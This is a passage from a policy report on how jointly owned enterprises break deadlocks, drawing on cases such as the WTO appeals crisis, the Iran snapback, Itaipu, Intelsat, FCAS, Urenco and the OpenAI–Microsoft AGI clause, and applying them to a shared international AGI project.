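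Two great powers would be very unlikely to let foreign troops enforce a tribunal's ruling on their own soil. The Brčko method would suit a shared AGI project better if the project's computers were in a third country that both partners trusted and neither could easily coerce.

### A veto over appointments

The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how one state can stop a neutral decision-maker from working without refusing to appear before it. Under the trade rules before 1995, a state that lost a case could block the ruling, because rulings took effect only if every member agreed. The WTO reversed that default, so a ruling now binds the loser unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

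The loser can appeal first, however, and the ruling does not take effect until the appeal ends. Appeals went to the Appellate Body, which had seven members, three of whom heard each case. Every WTO member had to consent to each appointment. The United States complained that the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers and blocked all new appointments from 2017. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear an appeal, so a losing state can suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing, even though the drafters had removed the loser's veto over rulings.

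In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada and other members agreed on a substitute appeals process for disputes among themselves. Arbitrators from a standing list now hear their appeals, and in December 2022 they decided the first one, about Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. The United States could not block this arrangement, because WTO rules already let members choose arbitration, but it never joined and so is not bound by it.

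A two-state project would have no group of willing members to fall back on. The owners could avoid the problem by keeping each panel member in office until a successor was appointed. The state that preferred the current panel members would then have a reason to delay replacing them, but there would always be someone to hear the case.

### A default that a veto could not stop

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran relied on a default rule instead of a neutral third party. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, but new sanctions need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members, including Russia and China, can veto them.

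Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, avoided this problem (UN News, 2025). Any participant in the agreement could notify the Council of a "significant" breach. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and if it failed, the old sanctions returned automatically, a mechanism diplomats called the snapback. A Russian veto would therefore only bring the sanctions back. The United States, Britain or France could restore them with a single veto, even if the other fourteen members wanted them to stay lifted.

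France, Germany and Britain gave notice in August 2025. The resolution failed on 19 September with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, so no veto was needed (United Nations, *10,001st Meeting*). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline failed by the same margin (United Nations, *10006th Meeting (PM)*). The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

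The Europeans also used the deadline to bargain, offering to extend it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to UN inspectors and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* quotes them as saying Iran "did not engage seriously", while Iran's foreign minister insisted that his country had made good proposals.

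Russia and China did not accept that the sanctions were back. Russia and its allies argued that the Europeans had failed to keep the agreement themselves and so had no right to invoke the snapback, according to The National's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025). Resolution 2231 named no neutral party to decide whether Iran had committed a significant breach or whether its accusers had lost their right to complain. The United States had the same problem in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, when it declared that it was restoring the sanctions. Most Council members held that it was no longer a participant and continued to treat the sanctions as lifted.

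The snapback worked as its drafters intended, since Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions' legal return. But it could not make them enforce sanctions they considered invalid, and it could not remove Iran's centrifuges. Iran responded by moving to suspend its agreement with the inspectors. An automatic penalty works best on things the complying states control, such as their own banks and ports. If the accused state keeps the dangerous equipment, the penalty may leave everyone else knowing less about it.

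### Drafting a clause for two states

Suppose states X and Y own an AGI project in equal parts, and X accuses Y of secretly copying a model. To prevent Y from blocking the dispute panel by refusing to appoint a member, as states did in 1950, X and Y could name every member, and substitutes, when they sign the treaty. If a seat were still empty after 14 days, a named outside official would fill it, and a second official would do so if the first declined. As in the Brčko arbitration, the presiding member could decide alone if the panel had no majority.

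A ruling is also easier to enforce if it does not require Y's cooperation. Y can disobey an order to stop using the project's computers. But if the ruling ends Y's permission to use them, and an operator in a third country has agreed to follow the panel's decisions, the operator can close Y's accounts without Y's consent. Technical measures such as divided keys could serve the same purpose.

A default can then discourage delay. Permission to run the model could expire every 90 days unless both states renewed it or the panel extended it. A state that refused to take part in a dispute would lose access along with its partner. But if X had a rival project at home, it might welcome a shutdown and could make a false accusation to cause one, so the panel needs the power to extend permission over X's objection. An unproven accusation should pause only the activity in question, and only for a few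 weeks. Having the panel judge accusations would answer one of Russia's complaints about the snapback, which had no neutral party to do this.

Good drafting can prevent a state from blocking a ruling through inaction, so that a state that wants to keep what the ruling took from it has to break the agreement openly. Drafting cannot protect the project from a host state that sends soldiers into the data centre.

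### Do states comply because they need each other?

A sceptic could reply that the wording hardly matters, because states obey an unwelcome ruling only when further cooperation is worth more to them than the dispute. If Y would lose 30 by complying and the project brings it 10 a year for another five years, it complies, because it would lose 50 by refusing. If the project has only one year left, Y would lose 10 by refusing, so it refuses.

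The cases partly fit this view. In 1950 the three governments had little cooperation left to lose with their accusers. The WTO members that set up substitute appeals did so voluntarily, because they wanted trade rules to keep working between them. But the cases come from agreements that ran into serious trouble, so they are poor evidence of how often states quietly comply.

The sceptic's argument also implies that drafting can affect compliance. If refusal in the last year triggered an automatic penalty worth 25, Y would lose 35 in total by refusing and 30 by complying, so it would comply. The Brčko tribunal applied this principle when it threatened to give the district to the other side. A well-written clause can therefore secure compliance when the value of cooperation is slightly less than the loss from the ruling, but it adds little when the partners need each other badly or when one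 of them has far more at stake than the penalty.

An AGI project could move from one of these situations to another. In its early years X and Y need each other's money and researchers, and most of their disputes concern budgets and sites. If a model later seemed likely to give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage, Y might value control at 300 and expect to need X much less afterwards. A penalty of 25 would then be too small to change Y's decision. A state is more likely to obey a ruling about where to build a data centre than one that requires it to surrender a finished model.

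### When a government overrides a company's owners

Firms that share a project have courts to enforce their contract, but a government can take control from the owners. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to give himself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Within days an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, put almost all of Wingtech's shares under a custodian and gave the deciding vote to an outside director, a neutral tie-breaker Wingtech had never agreed to. China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers ran short of them. The minister suspended his order in November, but the court's measures stayed in place.

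Owners who lose control in this way may also struggle to get compensation. Mondaq's *Andraous v. Netherlands* describes a claim that followed the rescue of Ennia, an insurance group in Curaçao, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands. In July 2018 the central bank, believing that Ennia was badly short of capital, obtained an emergency ruling from a local court that put the group under the bank's control. Abdallah Andraous, a manager who lost his posts and salary, sued the Netherlands under its investment treaty with Lebanon.

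In May 2026 the arbitrators dismissed Andraous's claim for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the takeover had violated the treaty. He had transferred his shares to a foundation in 2015, before the takeover, and the arbitrators held that the treaty did not protect his salary and pension rights. A firm that relies on such a treaty must still own a protected investment when the government acts, and even then it will usually receive money rather than regain its votes.

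The risk for firms A and B is that one firm's government removes the other's directors on national security grounds. If A's government did this, B could win an arbitration confirming its half of the votes, but courts in A's country might refuse to enforce the award as contrary to public policy. A would also argue that it had broken no promise, since its government had acted on its own. B could prepare for this with a put option that requires A to buy B's shares if A's government takes away B's votes. B would then have a claim for money against A, which courts in other countries could enforce, instead of a dispute with A's government.

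## What has happened in enterprises that states own together

Governments have owned businesses together for decades and divided decision-making power in different ways. Brazil and Paraguay own the Itaipu dam equally. Intelsat gave its members votes in proportion to their use of its satellites. France, Germany and Spain set out to develop a combat aircraft through their own national companies. A committee of three governments supervises Urenco, a commercial company that enriches uranium for power stations.

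### Itaipu's equal owners

Itaipu is a hydroelectric plant on the Paraná river, between Brazil and Paraguay. Its founding treaty of 1973, published as *Treaty concerning the hydroelectric utilization of the water resources* in the United Nations Treaty Series (1974), gives each country's state electricity business half of the company that runs the plant. The shares are "non-transferable", so neither country can buy the other out. Brazil lent Paraguay the $50 million it needed to pay for its half. Each country is entitled to half of the electricity and may buy whatever the other does not use. The treaty stays in force until both governments agree on something else.

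The governments of Brazil and Paraguay each name six of the twelve members of Itaipu Binacional's governing council, which decides on the budget and the terms for supplying electricity. At least four members from each country must attend, and the two countries then cast the same number of votes. If six Brazilians and four Paraguayans come, each side has four votes, and the council draws lots to decide which two Brazilians do not vote, according to Itaipu's *Composition of the Supervisory Board and Executive Board of Directors*. This keeps absences from giving either country a majority. But either country can still stop the council from deciding anything by keeping three of its own members away.

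At first, Brazil could break ties in daily management, but not on the budget, which the council decided. The six directors who ran the company decided by majority, and the director-general had a casting vote. A side agreement let Brazil name the director-general and two of the other five directors for the first ten years. A new statute removed the casting vote in May 1986. Under that statute, reproduced in *Annex A to the Treaty of the Itaipu* (1986), each country has a director-general of equal rank, and the company can take on obligations only if both directors-general sign.

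If the council cannot resolve a matter that the statute does not cover, the two governments settle it. Disagreements about the treaty itself go through "the usual diplomatic channels". This escalation process has no deadline and no neutral party to make the final decision. The treaty's only default rule is that a dispute must not delay or interrupt the plant's operation.

### Four months without a budget

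In May 2023 Enio Verri, Itaipu's Brazilian director-general, told a committee of Brazil's lower house that every decision needed consensus, so a "no" vote prevailed. He also explained why the partners disagree about the tariff, the price that both countries pay for Itaipu's power (Câmara dos Deputados, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023). Paraguay wants the highest possible tariff because it does not use all of its half of the power and has to sell the rest to Brazil, while Brazil, which consumes most of the electricity, wants the lowest. When the two sides settled the 2023 tariff, Paraguayan newspapers accused their directors of submitting to Brazil, and Brazilian newspapers criticised Verri for agreeing to pay so much.

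The treaty's financial annex, Annex C, sets the tariff equal to the company's costs. For decades the largest cost was the debt from building the dam. Itaipu finished repaying it on 28 February 2023, according to the Government of Brazil's *External Relations & Mines and Energy press release* (2023). The partners then had to decide who would benefit from the saving. They could lower the tariff, which would help Brazilian consumers, or keep it high and spend the money on public programmes in both countries.

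These programmes now cost about $1.51 billion a year, and Brazilian consumers pay roughly 80% of the plant's costs, according to Brasil 247's *Presidente do Paraguai rejeita redução da tarifa de Itaipu após 2026*. Alexandre Street, an academic in Rio de Janeiro quoted in the article, considers the spending a violation of the treaty. He says it grew rapidly after debt payments began to fall in 2022. In his view, it suits both governments because each gains money to spend at home while electricity customers pay, so the two owners are not simply opponents.

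The partners had already fought over the tariff and budget in 2022. Diário do Noroeste reports that they settled that dispute by agreeing on a higher official tariff, and that the Brazilian side used its share of the extra revenue to hold the price for Brazilian consumers at a level based on $18.97 per kilowatt a month. In effect, Paraguay received the increase without Brazil's customers paying it directly.

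A worse dispute followed after Santiago Peña became Paraguay's president in August 2023. He wanted to raise the tariff from the 2023 figure of $16.71 back to the 2022 figure of $20.75, an increase of 24%, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil and Paraguay deadlocked over Itaipu dam* (2024). Brazil refused. A former manager of Paraguay's electricity company told Prensa Latina (2024) that both countries would keep paying the 2023 price until they agreed on a new one. That default suited Brazil and gave it no reason to hurry.

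The budget had no such default. In January 2024 Paraguay's administrators held up the annual budget, so Itaipu could not authorise spending. The Brazilian Report interpreted this as a way of forcing Brazil to accept a higher tariff. Salaries and other payments fell behind. Brasil de Fato reported that a labour court in Foz do Iguaçu, Brazil, ordered Itaipu to pay one union's members their January salaries on the usual date. The court also threatened a fine of 300,000 reais a day and froze some of the company's money to make sure it paid.

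The two presidents met in January and failed to agree. In February the council released money until the end of March, but that deadline passed without agreement on a tariff and the budget froze again. The Brazilian Report said in April that staff had received an email telling them not to issue any document that would commit the company to spending. At the end of April the Brazilian president's chief of staff told the Senate that the two countries had reached a "deadlock".

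Brazil announced a settlement on 7 May 2024, but Paraguay said some details were still open (Fucuchima and Desantis, 2024, *Brazil heralds Itaipu dam tariff agreement, Paraguay says deal not yet done*). Two days later, Itaipu's council approved a tariff of $19.28 for 2024, 2025 and 2026, almost two-thirds of the way from the old price to Paraguay's demand. In return, Paraguay accepted that after 2026 the tariff would cover only operating costs. The partners also reused their 2022 solution. The official tariff went up, but the Brazilian side of Itaipu pays part of it back to keep the price for consumers at $17.66, which will cost $285 million in 2026.

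The budget had been frozen for about four months, apart from money released in February and March. No clause ended the deadlock. Without an agreement, the old tariff stayed in place, which benefited Paraguay's partner, but there was also no budget, and Paraguay used that to put pressure on its partner. Both then had something to lose by waiting, and their governments agreed on a deal that each could present at home as a success.

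### The unfinished revision of Annex C

The 2024 deal was supposed to lead to a permanent one. Annex C requires the partners to review it after 50 years, a period that ended in August 2023. It sets no deadline for finishing the review and does not specify what happens if they disagree, so the old terms continue.

The partners have missed every deadline they set. The first was December 2024. In February 2025 they agreed to sign a new annex on 30 May, as LatinNews' *Brazil and Paraguay advance on Itaipú Treaty revision* (2025) reported. But in April the press revealed that Brazilian intelligence had tried to obtain secret information about Paraguay's position on the tariff, and Paraguay suspended the talks. Brazil Reports' *Brazil, Paraguay resume Itaipu hydropower talks months after espionage operation fallout* (2025) says that Paraguay's foreign minister considered the matter closed in November,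 after he received a confidential report from Brazil. On 17 November the two foreign ministers agreed to resume talks in December, according to Laboissière (2025), in *Brazil and Paraguay to resume talks on Itaipu dam in December*. The dispute over spying had delayed the negotiations by more than seven months.

In January 2026 Peña rejected the lower tariff that the 2024 deal promised. He argued that Brazil still owed Paraguay a historical debt, which Itaipu was helping to pay through roads, hospitals, schools and policing. In March he and President Lula of Brazil nevertheless agreed to speed up the talks (MercoPress, *Lula y Peña acuerdan acelerar la revisión del tratado de Itaipú*, 2026). In April Verri said that the tariff would fall to between $10 and $12 in 2027 (Vilela, *Diretor brasileiro de Itaipu, Enio Verri garante tarifa reduzida em 2027*). Both parliaments will also have to approve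 any new annex, so either country can still veto it after its government has agreed.

| Year | Tariff, in dollars per kilowatt a month | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20.75 | Agreed |
| 2023 | 16.71 | Agreed |
| 2024 to 2026 | 19.28 | Agreed in May 2024 |
| 2027 | 10 to 12 | Brazil's aim, not agreed |

A lot of money depends on the last row. If the partners contract for the plant's full 14,000 megawatts, each dollar on the tariff brings in $168 million a year. Brazil's proposal would therefore cut annual revenue by about $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion, roughly the cost of all Itaipu's public programmes. For Paraguay, this is a national budget issue. Itaipu supplies about 86% of Paraguay's electricity and 9% of Brazil's.

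Paraguay's congress then removed President Peña, and Pedro Alliana took office on 6 November 2026. Fantin (2026), in *Crise paraguaia é novo entrave na renovação do Tratado de Itaipu*, called this a new obstacle to the treaty's revision. Alliana's government replaced most of Paraguay's members on Itaipu's council, and only the head of the state electricity company has served there since 2020. Its foreign minister hopes to settle the tariff before the current one expires on 31 December and to deal with Annex C during 2027, according to ABC Color's *Alliana viajará a Brasil para definir con Lula la tarifa de Itaipú* (2026). On 4 December the two presidents arranged for their negotiators to meet in Brasília on the 16th, as 5Días' *Paraguay y Brasil acuerdan fecha clave para negociar el Anexo C* reported.

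If they miss the new deadline, they may also disagree about which tariff applies by default. Brazil can cite the promise that the tariff will cover only operating costs after 2026, while Paraguay can cite early 2024, when the old price continued. The 2024 deal set a standard for the tariff but named no one to apply it. The same gap let Iran and its accusers argue about the snapback.

### How Intelsat reduced American control

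Intelsat began in 1964, when the United States was far ahead in satellite technology. Its members wanted a worldwide telephone and television network, which no member besides the United States could have built soon. The American member was Comsat, a private company Congress had created for the purpose. Comsat started with 61% of the investment and the votes, and also managed the system.

Comsat held 61% of the votes but could not decide important matters alone. On those, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points. Comsat therefore needed a total of 73.5%, so it had to win over members holding about a third of the remaining votes. The other members had 39% between them and could pass nothing that Comsat opposed.

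The interim agreement also contained a deadlock clause. If the governing committee had not decided certain matters within 60 days, the required margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. Comsat then needed the support of members with about 22% of the votes it did not hold, instead of 32%. The clause made decisions easier without bringing in an outsider, but it gave the most help to Comsat, the largest owner, because delay weakened every veto but its own.

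Other governments accepted these terms as temporary. European members objected that Comsat was the dominant owner, the manager and the buyer of satellites, and that American manufacturers won most of the work. The members had planned to bring a permanent agreement into force by 1970. They opened a conference in Washington in February 1969 but did not settle the text until May 1971. The interim agreement stayed in force while they negotiated, so the United States kept its advantages.

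The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973 and reduced American control in stages. Comsat kept managing the technical side under contract for another six years, while an international staff led by a director-general gradually took over. Every member state had one vote in an assembly that discussed general policy. A board of governors made the main business decisions. Its votes were weighted by investment, but no member could cast more than 40% of them.

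The board could pass a proposal with the support of at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the weighted votes, or with the support of all but three governors, whatever their shares. A member with 40% could block the first route on its own, but to block the second it needed three other governors to vote against the proposal too. The United States thus kept a strong position but lost its absolute veto.

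Intelsat reset each member's investment share every year to match its recent use of the satellites, with a small minimum for countries that used them very little. Members whose shares rose paid those whose shares fell. For example, if the system was worth $1 billion and a country's part of the traffic grew from 10% to 12%, the country would pay $20 million for the extra two points and receive more votes. This worked like a small compulsory buyout at a formula price, and no member had to start a dispute to trigger it.

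As other countries' traffic grew, Comsat's share fell to about a quarter in the early 1980s and about a fifth in the 1990s. Members did not have to renegotiate American voting power each time, because the formula adjusted it. The method depended on a measure that all members could check. This complicates proposals to copy Intelsat's voting rules in an AGI project, because a partner's contribution to research is harder to measure than minutes of telephone traffic.

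In 2001 Intelsat's members together ended their joint ownership by turning it into a private company. They left a small intergovernmental body to protect service to countries that depended on it. SES, a satellite company in Luxembourg, bought the business in July 2025. By then the former owners had other ways to carry their calls, so they no longer needed to govern a network together.

### FCAS and the companies below the governments

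France and Germany announced the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. They planned for a crewed fighter, drones and a data network to enter service around 2040, and most estimates put the total cost near €100 billion. The three governments share the development costs equally but have not formed a joint company. France's Dassault leads work on the fighter. Airbus represents Germany and does much of Spain's share of the work.

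That division led to a dispute over Dassault's authority as leader. Dassault is responsible for making the fighter work, but it has about a third of the work, while the German and Spanish parts of Airbus together have about two-thirds. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, complained that the company could not lead if its partners could outvote it and it could not choose its own subcontractors. Airbus answered that the partners had agreed to cooperate as equals and that Germany was not paying just to be a supplier.

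The first deadlock over these questions lasted about a year and a half. The governments agreed in May 2021 to begin the next phase, but the companies could not agree on its terms. Dassault also resisted sharing technology it had developed at its own expense. In November 2022 the governments announced a political agreement, and the following month Dassault and Airbus accepted a €3.2 billion contract. The governments could apply pressure because they were the only customers. But the compromise covered only one phase of research and postponed the argument about leadership.

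The dispute returned in 2025, when the partners had to plan an aircraft that would fly. According to German reports in July, Dassault was demanding about 80% of the work on the fighter. Trappier said he wanted clear authority to lead. In August President Macron and Chancellor Merz promised a decision by the end of the year, but their defence ministers failed to settle the matter in December and the two leaders missed the deadline.

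By February 2026 the companies' dispute had grown to include what kind of aircraft to build. Merz pointed out that France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, while Germany needed neither. Airbus said it would support building two different fighters if its customers asked. The partners could still have shared the drones and the network, but building separate fighters would have been a partial exit from the original plan.

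FCAS shows why an escalation ladder may fail even when it reaches heads of government. Macron and Merz could offer more money or move work between factories, but they could not easily give both Dassault and Airbus full authority over the same design. Dassault had also built France's current fighter, the Rafale, without Airbus, so it could threaten to go on alone. Paraguay cannot make a comparable threat, because it cannot leave with its share of a jointly owned dam.

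### Urenco's two levels of decision

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to develop centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Reactors need uranium enriched to a few per cent, but the same machines can produce material for bombs. The partners therefore separated business decisions from those that could spread nuclear weapons.

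The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco through holding companies, and two German energy companies, E.ON and RWE, share the remaining third. Urenco's board and managers negotiate with customers, set prices and plan production like those of an ordinary company. They do not need three governments to approve each sale to a power station in a country that already meets the treaty's conditions.

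A Joint Committee of the three governments oversees the company. It deals with safeguards against military use, the secrecy of centrifuge designs, transfers of technology and the conditions for supplying other countries. All three governments must agree to its decisions. If they disagree, the default is that the technology or uranium does not go to the new destination. Before Urenco could build a plant in the United States, the three governments had to make a separate treaty with Washington, which they signed in 1992.

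The committee faced a serious dispute over uranium exports to Brazil in the 1970s. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil nuclear technology, and Urenco was to supply enriched uranium for the reactors. Brazil had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many members of the Dutch parliament opposed the deliveries and wanted stricter control over any plutonium that Brazil extracted from used fuel. The Dutch government consented in 1978, after the three partners had negotiated over additional safeguards. The partners settled the dispute through political bargaining, in which the veto gave the Netherlands time and leverage.

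The separation of levels works less well when a shareholder wants to leave. After Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations, E.ON and RWE no longer had a strong reason to own an enrichment company and wanted to sell their shares. Britain announced in 2013 that it wanted to sell its third too. But a sale could put secret technology under a new owner, so the governments had to agree on the buyer and the safeguards. Their veto kept the sellers from leaving, and more than a decade later the ownership was still divided in the same way.

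Each of the three governments could veto a proposed transfer of Urenco's technology, but the veto could not stop an employee from stealing it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s and used them in that country's weapons programme.

### How the ties ended

The table gives one deadlock that has ended for each enterprise. It leaves out the disputes over Annex C and the next phase of FCAS because neither had been settled by the latest date described above.

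| Enterprise | Who has to agree | Deadlock | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itaipu | Both countries | Tariff and budget, about four months in 2024 | A deal between the governments with a separate price for Brazilian consumers |
| Intelsat | Members with enough weighted votes | Permanent agreement, February 1969 to May 1971 | A compromise that reduced American control in stages |
| FCAS | Three governments and their companies | Contract for the next phase, May 2021 to December 2022 | Political pressure and a deal between Dassault and Airbus |
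| Urenco | Three governments on exports and technology | Supplies to Brazil, from the mid-1970s to 1978 | Dutch consent after talks on safeguards |

Political bargaining ended all four disputes. Clauses did break ties at Intelsat, where a weighted vote could settle a budget or a satellite order against a member's wishes, and the yearly reset of voting shares prevented some arguments about power. But no vote could impose the permanent agreement on the United States. Itaipu's equal votes and Urenco's unanimity rule let each partner block a decision but gave them no way to resolve the disagreement.

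The option to leave had less effect than it would between firms. Itaipu's treaty forbids the transfer of shares, and Urenco's owners could not sell without the governments' approval. Intelsat's members gave up joint ownership only when they no longer needed it. The threat of leaving was strongest in FCAS, which had no shared plant and whose companies could design aircraft separately. That threat made a compromise harder to keep.

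The outcomes also depended on what happened during the delay. Brazil could keep paying the old tariff and wait until the missing budget began to hurt the company. The United States could wait as long as the interim agreement kept Comsat in charge, and the Netherlands could wait because refusing an export left the uranium where it was. In FCAS, the existing contract kept engineers working for a time, but the partners could not build the next aircraft under it.

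Four chosen cases cannot show how often states resolve deadlocks. Even a random sample of four in which bargaining ended every deadlock would be consistent with bargaining ending as few as about 40% of deadlocks overall. These four were not randomly selected. All are large, well documented and old enough to have had a serious dispute, which excludes projects that governments abandoned before they had anything to own. The disputes are also ones that reached parliaments and newspapers, so they probably don't include disagreements that a clause settled quietly.

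## Deadlock terms in AI partnerships and in proposals for a shared AGI project

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract in 2019 under which Microsoft would lose valuable rights when AGI arrived. They had to settle who decides whether a model counts as AGI, the question that divides A and B most sharply. Microsoft invested money, supplied computing power and received a licence to OpenAI's technology, and in October 2025 it held about 27% of OpenAI, but the two companies do not run a joint venture. Still, they changed their answer on who decides three times in less than seven years, and enough of the terms are public to show why.

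### Who could declare AGI

In 2019, OpenAI needed capital for computing power but did not want to build products to raise it. It chose instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). That definition does not specify which work to count or how to compare a system with the people who do it.

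Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and it and OpenAI added a financial test called "sufficient AGI". The Decoder reports that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits to which investors were entitled. Microsoft's own maximum was then $92 billion. The board would have judged a forecast rather than actual earnings, and Microsoft had to approve the forecasting method. Delay in agreeing on a method favoured Microsoft, because the board could not use the test without one and Microsoft kept its rights in the meantime.

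Fortune (2025) gives a simpler account, in which OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. The two accounts are compatible if Microsoft's approval applied only to the profit test and OpenAI's board could still rely on the original definition.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). They also agreed that Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI before then, so a ruling would no longer cut Microsoft off from the technology.

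| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Nothing announced depends on it |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until AGI | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | Until AGI | None |
| Rights to research methods | Not published | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
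| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Not published | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

A ruling would still have been worth a lot of money to OpenAI, which could have stopped sharing its revenue and sold its models through other cloud companies. The companies did not publish who would sit on the panel, who would fill an empty seat, how long the experts would have to decide or whether the loser could appeal. These gaps would have mattered most for the revenue payments. The rights to research methods would have ended by 2030 at the latest, but the payments had no final date, so OpenAI would have kept paying for as long as the panel failed to rule.

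The panel never had to rule in public. When OpenAI announced new funding and new partners in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement on OpenAI's website that the October terms still applied. They replaced those terms two months later. The immediate cause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft objected but took no legal action (Directions on Microsoft, 2026), and Altman reportedly spent several weeks negotiating the changes in person with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

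This was the top step of an escalation ladder, and it worked for the reason lawyers usually give, which is that chief executives have more to trade. OpenAI gained the right to use any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models, and it secured payments through 2030 that no longer depended on AGI. A settlement was easier than it would be for equal partners because Microsoft profits from OpenAI's growth as a large shareholder and had been free since October 2025 to pursue AGI alone or with others. The Decoder says the earlier contract had forbidden Microsoft from doing so until 2030.

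OpenAI (2026) describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" but does not mention the panel. Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause is dead. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI. The conclusion that the clause is dead is safe for the payments and the licence but less certain for the research methods, because the companies have not published what happened to that term.

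The panel existed only in the contract, and only for six months, so nobody learned whether experts could have agreed on an answer. But A and B could copy its replacement, a fixed end date. If B may sell the project's models until the end of 2032, whatever they can do by then, the partners never have to decide whether a model is AGI. Suppose B's sales rights are worth $10 billion a year. Compared with a clause that ended those rights exactly when AGI arrived, A loses about $30 billion if AGI arrives in 2029, and B loses about the same if it arrives in 2035. The partners can allow for both possibilities in the price when they sign. However, OpenAI wanted in 2019 to keep AGI itself out of a commercial licence, and a fixed date cannot do that. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft's licence will cover it for another four years.

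### What Stargate and SoftBank's venture have disclosed

OpenAI does own companies jointly with other partners. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a company that builds data centres, with the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment fund in Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took financial responsibility, OpenAI took operational responsibility, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. This division resembles a contract that gives each partner the final decision on its own subjects. The partners have not published how the board votes, whether Son has a casting vote or who decides questions that are both financial and operational.

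The choice of a site is such a question, since it affects both the cost and the running of a data centre. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that SoftBank and OpenAI had disagreed over terms including where to build, and that Stargate had not yet completed a deal for a single data centre. OpenAI had meanwhile arranged a large amount of capacity with Oracle, under the Stargate name but without SoftBank's money. This worked like a sole-risk clause, whether or not the contract contains one. OpenAI could do this because data centres are separate projects that different investors can finance.

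The SoftBank venture in Japan looks more like A and B's company. OpenAI owns half, and SoftBank Group and its telecommunications business together own the other half. The venture sells AI services to Japanese companies, and SoftBank promised to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across its own businesses. The partners have not disclosed the number of directors, the reserved matters, or any tie-break or right to leave. Because OpenAI develops the technology elsewhere, the venture's board does not decide what to train or whether a model is safe. If the partners separated, OpenAI would keep the models and SoftBank its customers.

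### Fifty-two per cent for the United States

No group of states has agreed to build AGI together, but several writers have proposed ways to do it. The most detailed plan is Intelsat for AGI, from the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published it. The plan borrows Intelsat's weighted voting. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips.

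The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", those that do not train the most advanced models on their own. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

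MacAskill supports the American majority because he thinks the United States would not join without it, and that the likely alternative is an AGI project under American control alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries influence over only a few decisions would preserve most of the benefits of an international project and avoid much of the bureaucracy. For MacAskill, those benefits are a monopoly that could slow down at dangerous moments and a check on any one country that might use AGI to become a dictatorship. This is the argument for giving one partner the final decision on everything except a list of matters subject to veto.

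The strength of those vetoes depends on whose shares count in the vote. The table below is calculated from the plan's percentages and does not appear in the plan.

| Shares that vote | Total votes | Two-thirds | United States alone | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 66.7 | 52 | 67 |
| All but the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 60 | 52 | 67 |
| All but the 23% for later buyers | 77 | 51.3 | 52 | 67 |
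| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 44.7 | 52 | 67 |

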